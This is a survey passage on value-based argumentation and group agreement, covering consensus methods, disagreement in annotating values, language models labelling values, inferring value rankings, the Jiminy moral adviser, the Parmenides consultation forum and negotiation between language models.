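A group can look for the smallest changes that would bring its members to the same choice, instead of an average. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) finds such changes for PROMETHEE II, a method for ranking options on several weighted criteria. The members keep different weights but must agree on the best option. One version minimises the total change, which may place most of the burden on one person, and the other minimises the largest change any member has to make.

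The idea can be applied to the diesel panel by counting how many times each expert must swap two neighbouring values. For all three to accept the ban, Expert 1 has to move the environment above fairness and infrastructure, which takes two swaps, and the others need not change. For all three to reject it, Expert 2 has to make one swap and Expert 3 two. Accepting the ban therefore takes fewer swaps in total, but Expert 1 makes all of them. The largest individual concession is two swaps either way, so that criterion favours neither outcome.

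*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) proposes a related principle, that decisions based on the group's value system should stay as close as possible to the decisions its members' own value systems would lead to. The Borda ranking does poorly by this standard in the diesel case because it reverses the decision of two of the three experts.

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow several agreements instead of requiring a single consensus. Each participant sets a limit on how far an agreement may depart from their own value system. A program then moves each participant's position step by step towards those of participants with similar views, while also pulling it back towards where it started. This pull is stronger for values that the participant weights heavily. If two participants' positions are further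 apart than either one's limit allows, the program cuts the link between them. Participants who remain connected form a group with its own agreed value system.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on the same two surveys, with 876 participants in the Dutch one. The narrowest limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and wider limits produced 8, 3 and finally 1. They preferred the 8 groups, which matched people's values almost as well as the 45 did. One of the 8 groups ranked becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands as its first choice of policy, and another ranked it last. The 36 countries in the European survey split into 11 groups, 2 groups or 1. When there were two groups, one contained most Western European countries and the other contained most Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal.

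Participants were generally closer to their group's value system than to the single consensus from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This is unsurprising because smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, and the comparison used the satisfaction measure that the new method is designed to maximise. The limits also came from the distances between participants in the data, not from the participants themselves, so the test does not show how far real people would be willing to move. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if the groups live apart. If it needs one policy for everyone, it still has to choose among eight rankings.

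## Finding out which values people hold and how they rank them

Every method described so far needs three inputs: the arguments, the value each one promotes, and each party's ranking of those values. A small mistake in any of them can change the result. In the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation, researchers worked out the rankings from how people divided points among policies and the reasons they gave.

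### How far one error can reach

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the literature. It has two arguments:

- Cameras: install speed cameras, to save lives (life).
- Tracking: do not install them, because they record where people drive (freedom).

The argument Tracking, which promotes freedom, attacks the argument Cameras, which promotes life, and Cameras is the only topic. Party 1 ranks life > freedom > security, and party 2 ranks security > life > freedom. Both rank life above freedom, so the attack fails for both and they agree completely.

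| Inputs | Party 1 | Party 2 | Minimal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | accepts Cameras | accepts Cameras | 1 |
| Tracking gets the label "security" | accepts Cameras | rejects Cameras | 0 |
| Party 2's ranking has life and freedom swapped | accepts Cameras | rejects Cameras | 0 |
| Tracking gets the label "fact" | rejects Cameras | rejects Cameras | 1 |

All of these errors are plausible. Burglars could use the records to see when a house is empty, so one reader might label Tracking as an argument about security. Another might label it a fact, since the cameras do record number plates. Labelling it a fact reverses both verdicts but leaves agreement at 1, so the error can't be detected from the degree of agreement.

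A group can guard against such errors by repeating the calculation with every combination of labels that a reasonable reader might choose. This is quick for two arguments, but ten arguments with two plausible labels each have 1,024 combinations.

### Readers disagree about which value an argument promotes

Part of the difficulty is that researchers often use the word "value" without defining it, as Morgan and Wyner found when they surveyed 57 papers for *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*. The papers that do define it mostly describe values as abstract principles that guide behaviour, and many draw on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other and competing ones on opposite sides. For example, benevolence (concern for the people close to us) is next to universalism (concern for all people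 and for nature). A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

Even with a fixed list of values, readers often choose different labels for the same argument. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator might connect this with universalism, because more parties give more people a chance to take part, while another might connect it with achievement and personal security, because such a system deals with problems better.

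Homayounirad and colleagues studied a collection of arguments that several people had labelled independently. They used the eight most common values and the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the usual scale, agreement was substantial for dependability (a kind of benevolence), moderate for personal security, caring and control of resources, and only fair for achievement, societal security and universalism. They suggest that people read achievement more subjectively than universalism because it is closer to personal experience, but agreement was only fair for both. All the annotators had a Western background, so a more varied group might disagree more.

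Homayounirad and colleagues also trained models to predict which arguments would divide the annotators. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A model trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.80. Models that first predicted each annotator's labels and then compared them scored at most 0.36, worse than random guessing at 0.51. A moderator could use the direct method to find arguments that need a follow-up question, but it doesn't show what the different readings are.

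Only some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. If two people sincerely see different values in the same argument, there may be no correct label, and Bench-Capon's assumption that all parties share the function *val* fails. Each party could instead use its own labels to work out which attacks succeed. Kampik and Nieves's degrees would still apply, because they compare only the resulting extensions. Objective acceptability would become much rarer, because an argument would have to be accepted under every plausible labelling as well as every ranking.

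### Language models as annotators

A large consultation produces thousands of arguments, and language models can label them by value cheaply. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values, and analysed the 20 models that answered reliably. On average, a model's first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and one of its top three choices matched 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, reached 85.9% with its first choice. The two people who independently labelled each text chose the same value 62.4% of the time.

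These results don't show that the best model labels values better than people do, because the reference labels came from two other language models. Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the texts on which those two models agreed, about a third of the texts both had labelled, and then selected the highest-scoring ones. This selection probably made the test texts easier to label than ordinary text, and it favours readings that language models share. Still, at least one of the two human annotators supported the reference label for 95% of the texts.

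About half of the errors (50.9%) replaced a value with its neighbour on the circle, roughly twice the share expected from the models' general preference for certain labels. Many errors ran mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of universalism texts as benevolence (80% for one model), but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. Averaging over many texts does not remove such one-sided errors.

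In a value-based framework, confusing two neighbouring values can make people appear to agree when they don't. Suppose a council can fund either overseas aid (universalism) or help for local families (benevolence), and each proposal attacks the other. Two parties with opposite rankings accept different proposals, so their agreement on overseas aid is 0. If a model labels both proposals "benevolence", each attack succeeds for both parties. Both parties then have the same two extensions, one for each proposal, and their measured agreement is 1.

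Values are much harder to identify in unselected political text. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested models on sentences from English news articles and manifestos, using the 19-value list. A sentence could express several values, and about half expressed none. The best result, an F1 of 0.314 averaged over the values, came from a small model they trained on this task. The best general-purpose language model scored 0.241 without training examples. Yeste and Rosso describe the language models' scores as a lower bound. The language models were open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind those available at the end of 2026.

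They also tried giving the models the whole document, which improved the trained models but not the general-purpose ones. Adding short definitions of values and contrasts between them raised every model's average score by 0.013 to 0.030. For the general-purpose model they examined more closely, almost all of the gain came from choosing definitions relevant to the sentence, since random ones made little difference.

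In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a labelling system built on GPT-4.1 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62 on 240 examples, while two people agreed with each other at 0.75 when deciding which values were present.

Models are even less reliable when they rate how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked several models for ratings from −10 to 10. For 48% of the items, some models rated the text as supporting the value and others as opposing it. When the models compared texts with one another instead, this fell to 29%. This gives some support to Bench-Capon's decision to use rankings, which need only comparisons, although his rankings compare values, not texts.

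### Rankings inferred from choices

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people how important each value is to them. Critics object that a standard list ignores context and leaves out values that matter in a particular decision. Inferring rankings from people's choices avoids this problem because the choices concern the actual decision, but several rankings can explain the same choice. For example, someone who installs solar panels may care most about sustainability or about saving money. The person's own explanation can help show which ranking is correct.

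In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) compared participants' choices with their reasons in the Súdwest-Fryslân data. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 of them gave written reasons, 3,229 in total. Four annotators had identified the values in these reasons, and Liscio and colleagues used the five most common values.

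Their choice-based method first links each value to the policies for which at least 20 reasons mention it. A value then scores all the points that a participant gave to the policies linked to it. In their example, a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points:

| Value | Linked policies | Score from choices | Score after one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | all six | 100 | 70 |
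| Cooperation | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 1, 2, 5 | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness scores 100 for every participant because it is linked to every policy. It therefore ranks first, or joint first, for everyone, whatever they chose. A measure of agreement based on these rankings would show the whole municipality agreeing on its most important value, purely because of how the method works.

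### When choices and reasons conflict

People may explain a choice by citing a value that their choices seem to rank low. Liscio and colleagues give priority to the stated reasons, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that to value something is partly to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. On this view, a value that influenced a choice should appear in the person's explanation.

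One of their methods corrects the links between values and policies for each participant. If the reason given for a policy mentions one value, but the ranking based on the participant's choices places an unmentioned value higher, the method deletes the link between the unmentioned value and the policy. The last column of the table applies this rule to a case that is not in their paper. The participant gives 30 points to policy 3, which leaves energy to the market, and mentions only leadership as the reason. The method therefore deletes that policy's links to cost-effectiveness and cooperation, and each of those values loses 30 points. Leadership rises from fourth to third, and nature rises from third to joint first, although the participant says nothing about nature.

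Other methods use reasons only to break ties, compare the reasons a participant gives for different policies, or ignore the choices and count how often each value appears in the reasons. A combined method applies the corrections one after another.

Rankings based on people's choices differ greatly from rankings based on their reasons. Leadership came first in the average ranking from reasons, but last or tied for last with self-determination in the average ranking from choices. Liscio and colleagues also measured the distance between each participant's two rankings. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put it in opposite orders and 1 if only one ranking has it tied, so the maximum for five values is 20. The average distance was 8, equivalent to reversing four of the ten pairs.

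To find out which rankings were better, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged pairs of values on which the methods differed. Where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the choice-based method did. Counting the reasons alone did almost as well. This supports using reasons, but the evaluators' judgments are a weak standard of comparison, because they agreed on only 122 (45%) of the 269 pairs they both judged and nobody asked the participants themselves.

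Labelling errors carry over into the rankings. When a language model trained on the annotated reasons replaced the human annotators, its labels reached an F1 of 0.64, and the combined method's rankings moved by 1.88 on average, slightly less than the effect of reversing one pair of values. In the camera example, reversing one pair was enough to reduce agreement from 1 to 0.

A conflict between choices and reasons may also be genuine, since people do not always act on the values they profess. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose that a program go back to the participants whose two rankings differ most and ask whether it has understood them correctly. They simulated this by revealing the human annotators' labels for the selected participants. The strategy did no better than picking participants at random, because it tended to select people who had written few reasons. A ranking based on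 one or two reasons consists mostly of ties, so its large distance from the ranking based on choices reflects missing information more than inconsistency.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that people make moral choices by intuition rather than reasoning. If he is right, the reasons people write down may show what they consider a respectable justification rather than what moved them. Liscio and colleagues set this question aside because they want to support deliberation, not explain individual moral choices. That seems defensible for a council that has to justify its policy in public, but written reasons would be a poor basis for predicting how residents will behave.

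### Rankings that form during a debate

All these methods assume that people already have a ranking. Searle, whose account of reasons for action Bench-Capon otherwise follows, objected that people usually arrive at an order of preference by deliberating. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon respond by making the rankings part of the debate.

In one framework, an argument can attack either another argument or an attack between arguments. For example, one speaker says that today will be dry because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another says that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels the attack from the CNN forecast. The second replies that CNN is statistically more accurate, and that statistics are a better guide than instinct.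 This last argument decides between the two reliability claims in CNN's favor, so the rain forecast wins.

Preferences between values work in the same way. "Life ranks above property" becomes an argument that attacks any attack that an argument promoting property makes on one promoting life. The opposite preference, "property ranks above life", attacks that argument, and the parties can give reasons for either preference. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that such a layered debate can be rewritten as an ordinary Dung graph, with extra arguments such as "A defeats B" representing the attacks. If the graph includes every complete ranking as an argument, the objectively acceptable arguments are exactly the sceptically acceptable ones. Including every ranking is practical only when there are few values.

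A ranking can also emerge from a dialogue in which a proponent defends an argument against an opponent. Modgil and Bench-Capon give an example with the same form as the three-argument ring about Hal. In Hal's case, the proponent claims that Hal may take the insulin (life), and the opponent answers that he must leave Carla's property alone (property). The proponent ranks life above property, and the opponent does the reverse. The proponent can then withdraw the preference and defeat the opponent's argument with the third one, that Hal must replace the insulin (property). Hal's permission to take the insulin attacks this duty, but the attack fails because the opponent has put property first. The proponent wins without committing to any ranking, which should be possible when the argument is objectively acceptable. Earlier versions of the game required the proponent to commit to one.

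If people have no complete and stable ranking of their values, a method that requires one may produce a ranking they don't hold. This problem is partly avoidable because a debate needs far less than a complete ranking. As Modgil and Bench-Capon state it, the guarantee of a single preferred extension requires an audience to rank two values only if an argument for one attacks an argument for the other. Fifteen values form 105 pairs, but a debate with 20 attacks requires at most 20 comparisons. In the road debate, nobody has to compare freedom with the budget, because no argument about one attacks an argument about the other.

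This reply deals with gaps in a ranking but not with instability. If a person puts life above freedom one day and freedom above life the next, and an argument based on one value attacks an argument based on the other, the verdict can change too. The comparisons must also be consistent with each other. Someone who prefers life to freedom, freedom to the budget, and the budget to life has compared every pair. But if three arguments based on these values attack one another in a ring, all three attacks could succeed, and the person would then accept none of the arguments.

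### Priorities that depend on context

A person's value ranking may seem unstable when it is a consistent response to different circumstances. *CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives a software agent a default order of values and lets specific contexts change it. The example is an automatic garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and conserving water. The program connects the first value to whether the garden is wet and the second to how much water it uses, both of which it can observe. By default, watering comes first, so the sprinkler turns on.

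A context consists of a set of conditions and a list of changes to the model, which take effect when all the conditions hold. If two contexts conflict, the more specific one applies, which is the one whose conditions include all of the other's and at least one more. For instance, a context for drought could rank conservation first, and a context for drought just after planting could rank watering first again. But if a drought context and a heatwave context conflict, neither is more specific, and the method cannot combine them directly. The modeller has to add another context for a heatwave during a drought.

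A group's degree of agreement applies only to the circumstances in which its members' rankings hold. Two gardeners who both put watering first in normal weather agree about using the sprinkler, but may disagree completely in a drought. Similarly, residents' rankings inferred from an energy consultation may be a poor guide to what they think about hospitals.

### Values that filter which arguments people form

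In Bench-Capon's model, all parties recognise the same arguments and use their values to choose between them. In motivated reasoning, values have an effect earlier, because people use only the information that suits them. Zurek and Wyner (2022) model this in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* by giving each person a minimum standard for each value, much as someone who cares about taste refuses coffee that another person would drink.

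Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, combine this filter with a system that builds arguments from premises and rules. Each person scores a statement on every value, and the statement passes only if no score falls below that person's minimum. In their first example, where the two values could be safety and privacy, the scale runs from 0 to 3:

| Person | Minimum for safety | Score | Minimum for privacy | Score | Result |
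|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | passes |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | fails on privacy |

If the statement was available as a premise, the second person replaces it with its negation and argues from that. People can therefore contradict each other even though each has a consistent set of arguments. They can also still agree on a conclusion. In another of Wallner and colleagues' examples, one person has two arguments for a conclusion. The other has filtered out a premise that the first argument needs, but both people accept the second argument.

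The filter does not apply to premises that the model treats as certain. This exemption is a weaker safeguard against wishful thinking than Bench-Capon's rule that facts always rank highest, because a person may still discard an unwelcome factual claim if it is uncertain.

A shared graph can overstate agreement when people's values filter which arguments they recognise. Suppose one party puts life first and another puts freedom first, and the only arguments are Cameras and the objection that cameras intrude on privacy. Without a filter, both parties accept the objection, so their agreement on it is 1. If the first party's values keep it from forming the objection, only the second accepts it and agreement is 0. It is therefore worth asking the parties which arguments they recognise before calculating their agreement.

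## Systems that seek moral agreement among stakeholders

Designers who know a group's arguments and priorities can build them into a machine that acts for the group. One detailed proposal is the Jiminy adviser, which advises an autonomous device based on its stakeholders' moral views. The device may have to decide in real time, without consulting the stakeholders. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that the adviser therefore stores a set of rules for each stakeholder and constructs that stakeholder's arguments from them.

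### A smart home with one order of values

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a house whose sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, alert the parents or also alert the police. The family, the manufacturer and the legal system each supply norms, and each norm carries one or more values. Together with the sensor readings, the norms yield five arguments:

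- A, from the parents: do not call the police, because parents should deal with their child's bad behaviour (health, responsibility, autonomy).
- B, from the law: call the police, because a minor is breaking the law (health, legality).
- C, from the manufacturer: do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it (service to customers, privacy).
- D, from the child: smoking for medical reasons does not count as illegal behaviour.
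- E, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

E disposes of D, and B conflicts with both A and C, so there are two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. Bench-Capon would use a ranking to decide which attacks succeed. Liao and colleagues find the extensions first and then compare the values they contain, using a single order for the whole system: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, service to customers, health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if it can match each of the other's values with one that ranks at least as high. Legality comes first, so {B, E} wins and the house calls the police. (Under an alternative principle, the two extensions tie.)

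The family and the manufacturer promote five values between them and the law promotes two, but the number of values does not matter. Any extension that contains the top value beats any extension that lacks it, so whoever sets the order of values largely determines the outcome. Liao and colleagues describe the choice of order as an open problem and suggest that certification authorities could set it, or the user if the device is not critical.

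### The four levels of the Jiminy adviser

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop the fixed order because the stakeholders may not agree on one. They also reject majority rule. Their example is a smart speaker in Norway whose recordings suggest a serious danger to society. The stakeholders supply six norms:

| Stakeholder | Condition | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Law | the manufacturer made the device | comply with the law |
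| Law | the manufacturer does business legally in Norway | comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Household | the device collects user data | protect privacy |
| Household | the device finds a threat | report it |
| Manufacturer | the device finds a threat | collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | the company is registered in Norway | this counts as doing business legally there |

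The first five norms impose obligations, and the last one classifies a fact. A stakeholder can also supply permissions, which create exceptions. An argument applies one or more norms to the facts. Facts override classifications, and facts, classifications and permissions all override obligations. Conflicting obligations have equal priority.

The adviser looks for agreement at four levels and can stop as soon as the extensions contain no conflicting obligations:

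1. It considers each stakeholder separately. The law accepts legal compliance, the household accepts privacy (which defeats its own argument for reporting the threat), and the manufacturer accepts data collection. Each of these conflicts with the other two.
2. It puts all the arguments into one graph. There are two preferred extensions, one with data collection and reporting, the other with privacy. Legal compliance is in neither, so its conflicts disappear, although nobody has conceded anything.
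3. It pools the norms, so that one argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's classification now triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. This new argument conflicts with data collection, and there are three extensions instead of two.
4. It applies norms of its own, which rank the stakeholders according to the context. The speaker collects data, so the law takes priority over the manufacturer. It has found a threat, so the law also takes priority over the household.

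Only one extension remains, in which the speaker complies with the law and the GDPR and reports the threat. It does not protect the user's privacy or collect data without permission. The speaker therefore follows the household's norm about reporting threats but not its norm about privacy.

Pooling the norms works better in a variant where the law has a permission not to protect privacy in place of its GDPR norm. The permission defeats the privacy argument, and the adviser selects legal compliance and reporting without ranking the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues also treat the permission as defeating the argument for data collection, which is odd because collecting data without consent is one way of not protecting privacy.

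If the fourth level also fails, Liao and colleagues suggest that the adviser could leave the device free to choose, or pass on the obligations from a largest possible set of extensions that do not conflict. They give no general rule for choosing between such sets. In a short summary with the same title, Liao, Pardo and colleagues add that designers can specify a final default for each situation, since they have to identify the morally sensitive situations in advance anyway. They would still not settle every conflict before the device goes on sale, because its stakeholders may change and the adviser keeps a record of who supported each decision.

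### Priorities between stakeholders

The adviser's priorities rank stakeholders and apply only under stated conditions, whereas a value ranking belongs to one party and applies wherever arguments based on those values conflict. For instance, if the recordings contained no threat, another of the adviser's norms would give the household priority over the law. By the same definitions, the speaker would then protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but drop the general duty to comply with the law. This strange result arises because the model treats legal compliance and privacy as incompatible, even though the GDPR is itself a privacy law.

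The people who write the priorities have considerable power, and Liao and colleagues take the priorities as given. A test modelled on objective acceptability shows how much depends on them. The three stakeholders can be ranked in six orders. With the threat present, the speaker complies with the GDPR under all six, because the definitions always rank an argument that draws on both the law and the manufacturer above one that draws on the manufacturer alone. It reports the threat under the three orders that place the law above the household, and protects privacy under the other three. The only contested choice the designers have to defend in this case is whether to rank the law or the household higher.

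Values would also explain why the household wants privacy and give some basis for predicting its view of a situation that its norms do not cover. Contextual priorities have the advantage that nobody has to settle on one ranking of privacy and security for all situations.

### Parmenides and public consultation

Parmenides, a web forum from the University of Liverpool, uses values to identify why citizens disagree with a policy. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney present it in *PARMENIDES* as an alternative to both unstructured bulletin boards and systems that require citizens to learn a theory of argument.

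Cartwright and Atkinson, in *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, compare it with a British petition to repeal the 2004 ban on hunting with dogs. The petition attracted 43,867 signatures, but it combined complaints about animal welfare, livelihoods, an ignored enquiry and much else. The government could not tell which complaints each signatory cared about, so it could only send everyone the same reply.

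Parmenides divides the case for repeal into five arguments, which appeal to prosperity, animal welfare, equality, consistency and tolerance. The argument from prosperity has four steps:

1. The ban harms people who make a living from hunting.
2. Repeal would create jobs in the countryside.
3. More jobs would promote prosperity.
4. Prosperity is worth promoting.

Citizens using the forum first say whether they agree with the case as a whole. Those who disagree then answer questions about its parts, without needing to know the underlying theory. A citizen who rejects step 2 disputes a prediction, which the government could answer with evidence about rural jobs. One who accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth disputes the value itself, so evidence about jobs would be irrelevant. Citizens can then build their own position from drop-down menus, with a little room for free text. An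 analysis program draws the arguments as a graph and shows officials which steps people reject most often.

As Cartwright and Atkinson describe the procedure, only opponents answer the detailed questions, so the answers don't distinguish between people who support repeal for different reasons. Someone who accepts both prosperity and animal welfare as values worth promoting also hasn't said which they rank higher.

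The Structured Consultation Tool and the Critique Tool came later. In the first, according to Atkinson and Wyner, the government's answers are the defaults, and a citizen who changes one is asked further questions about its justification, such as whether the source for a factual claim is credible. In the Critique Tool, the citizen proposes a policy and the program criticises it from the government's standpoint.

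Atkinson and Wyner's survey describes these designs but reports no trials with citizens. The nearest evidence comes from other platforms that display debates as diagrams. Experts and policy makers who evaluated one for Tambouris, Dalakiouridou and Panopoulou (2011) saw great potential in it for understanding complex legislation, but wanted it to be easier to use before large numbers of people took part. In *Citizens’ Evaluation of an Online Argument Visualisation Platform for eParticipation*, most users found such a platform understandable and would use it again, though its logic frustrated some. These results suggest that citizens can cope with structured debate, but they do not show that questions about values correctly identify where people disagree, or that governments respond better as a result.

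### Language models that negotiate

Some recent systems have language models negotiate in ordinary language, with no argument graph. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. Another model wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that minimises cost and one that maximises quality. For each dilemma, the model and its copy held eight separate dialogues of up to seven rounds each.

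A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the two sides had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored a final summary of the plan from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Dialogues without such an agreement scored 0. Training then made the moves in higher-scoring dialogues more likely.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the resulting model with the original model and with a single-agent version they had trained for Collective Agency without negotiation. They tested the models on 100 new conflicts and 100 open-ended questions, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the first model in each pair when the models sampled their answers. It excludes cases where the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers.

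| Comparison | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, conflicts | Collective Agency, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent against original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation-trained against original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that negotiation training made the model better at resolving conflicts, while training for the objective alone made it worse. They did not test the parts of their method separately, so the gain might come more from practice with dilemmas than from negotiating.

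During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. In the final test, the average number of rounds fell from 2.07 to 1.64. However, speed is a poor sign of quality, because the single-agent version needed only 1.67 rounds but was worse than the original at resolving conflicts. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. The scoring encourages this because it gives no credit to a dialogue that correctly identifies an irreconcilable difference.

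Two copies of a model may also share a bias. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, steered three models towards one value while a simulated user pressed for the opposite one over ten turns. Before any steering, all three favoured universalism over power, and self-direction over security. The side that matched the model's original bias usually prevailed. A negotiated plan may therefore depend more on the model's bias than on the parties' arguments.

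Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Agents*, list further weaknesses of negotiation between language models, including an advantage for agents that speak first or more articulately. They propose giving each stakeholder an agent that ranks the options, then combining the rankings with a voting rule such as Borda. In tourism, for example, the agents could represent travellers, hotels and local communities. They have not tested the proposal. They cite an earlier comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to favour overall utility.

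### What an argument graph would add

One of Anantaprayoon and colleagues' dilemmas concerns a therapist whose client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona defends confidentiality and the other seeks justice for the prisoner. The negotiation-trained model recommends guiding the client towards a voluntary confession to the authorities. A small graph, which is not in their paper, shows what this agreement depends on:

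- Silence: do not report the client (confidentiality).
- Report: tell the authorities (justice).
- Persuade: get the client to confess, which makes a report unnecessary (justice).
- Refusal: the client will not confess (fact).

The arguments Silence and Report attack each other, Persuade attacks Report, and Refusal attacks Persuade. Without Refusal, Persuade defeats Report for both parties because Persuade and Report share a value, so both parties accept Silence and Persuade. If the client refuses, Refusal defeats Persuade. The party that puts confidentiality first then accepts Silence, and the other accepts Report. The graph shows that the negotiated plan has postponed the moral disagreement, which returns if the client refuses.

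The Jiminy adviser can trace its decisions in the same way. It can show the household that legal compliance defeated privacy in the speaker's decision because the threat gave the law priority. A language model can write an equally fluent explanation, but that explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

The drawback is that somebody has to build the graph. Jiminy's stakeholders must foresee the sensitive situations, write norms for them and agree on which conclusions conflict. In Parmenides, an administrator must write every argument and menu option. Language models could draft the graphs, but they make systematic errors when they label values, so the parties would still need to check the result. That effort is easier to justify for a public policy or a widely sold device than for a single private dispute.

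### The case for maximising agreement

With or without a graph, a system needs some standard for choosing between options. An obvious candidate is the option with the highest degree of agreement. The case for it can run as follows:

1. A system that acts for several people should choose the option that serves the group best and is most likely to be right.
2. The stakeholders in the model are the people whose preferences should count.
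3. The mean degree of agreement shows how well an option serves them as a group.
4. Agreement among people with different values is evidence that an option is right.
5. If preferences about one value keep agreement low, the system may discount that value.
6. Therefore, the system should choose the option with the highest mean agreement, discounting divisive values where necessary.

The smart speaker example shows that the standard must be applied with care even if all the premises are true. At the first level, each stakeholder accepts exactly one of the five obligations. If the topic is those five, the best compromise is to accept none of them, as in the committee whose members each wanted a different option. Accepting none gives minimal and mean agreement of 4/5, while the adviser's actual decision has a mean of only 1/3. Maximising agreement would therefore leave the speaker with no obligations,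 largely because a stakeholder's silence counts as rejection. A defender of the standard can reply that the topic should contain only complete plans of action on which every stakeholder has taken a position.

The smart speaker's model leaves out visitors whose voices the device records and possible victims of the threat. Even with a complete list of people, the result can depend on how the designer groups them into stakeholders. Suppose the household wants a recording kept private, while the law and the manufacturer want it shared. Sharing then has a mean agreement of 2/3. If the designer instead counts two parents and a teenager separately, and all three want privacy, privacy wins with 3/5, although nobody has changed their mind. The designer could give each group a fixed weight, but then the weights would decide the outcome. Minimal agreement stays the same when one stakeholder is split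 into three with the same view, but on a disputed yes-or-no question it is 0 for both answers, so it cannot decide between them. There seems to be no neutral way to count, so the list of stakeholders needs its own public justification.

A high mean agreement may not justify overriding a minority, because the mean doesn't measure how much is at stake for those who disagree or how often they have been outvoted before. If nine of ten residents want a camera in a shared hallway, installing it has a mean agreement of 9/10, whether the tenth resident mildly dislikes cameras or is hiding from a violent former partner. Over ten such decisions, the mean is still 9/10 whether the same resident loses every time or each resident loses once.

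Defenders of the mean can answer that someone has to lose, and that letting one person overrule nine is usually worse. This is a good answer when the stakes are similar and the losers change from one decision to the next. In other cases, the group could first exclude options that violate basic rights and then choose the remaining option with the most agreement. People will disagree about which rights are basic, but they can settle that before they know who will benefit.

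Agreement can be evidence of rightness on factual questions. If three independent judges each have a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right about 78% of the time. This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that the judges do not share the same errors. Two copies of one language model clearly do share errors, as do people who all rely on one mistaken report. For conflicts between values, Bench-Capon started from the idea that both sides may be reasonable, so it is also doubtful that there is a right answer.

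A better defence is that when people with opposite rankings accept the same conclusion, as both audiences do in Coleman's version of Hal's case, the conclusion does not depend on the ranking they dispute. This makes the conclusion easier to justify to each of them, though it does not make it true. Such agreement also gives people who must live with a decision a reason to cooperate. Both benefits support the claim that agreement is a source of legitimacy, which is weaker than the claim in the argument.

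The least plausible premise is that a divisive value should be discounted. A value can divide a group because some members have much more to lose, as with privacy for the resident in hiding. Discounting it would remove their objection without answering it. In Hal's case, deleting the value of life produced complete agreement, but on the conclusion that he should not have taken the insulin. The rule would also reward manipulation, since a manufacturer that disliked privacy protections could make privacy look divisive by ranking it last. And in a dispute between two values, both have the same impact on agreement, so measuring that impact cannot show which to discount.

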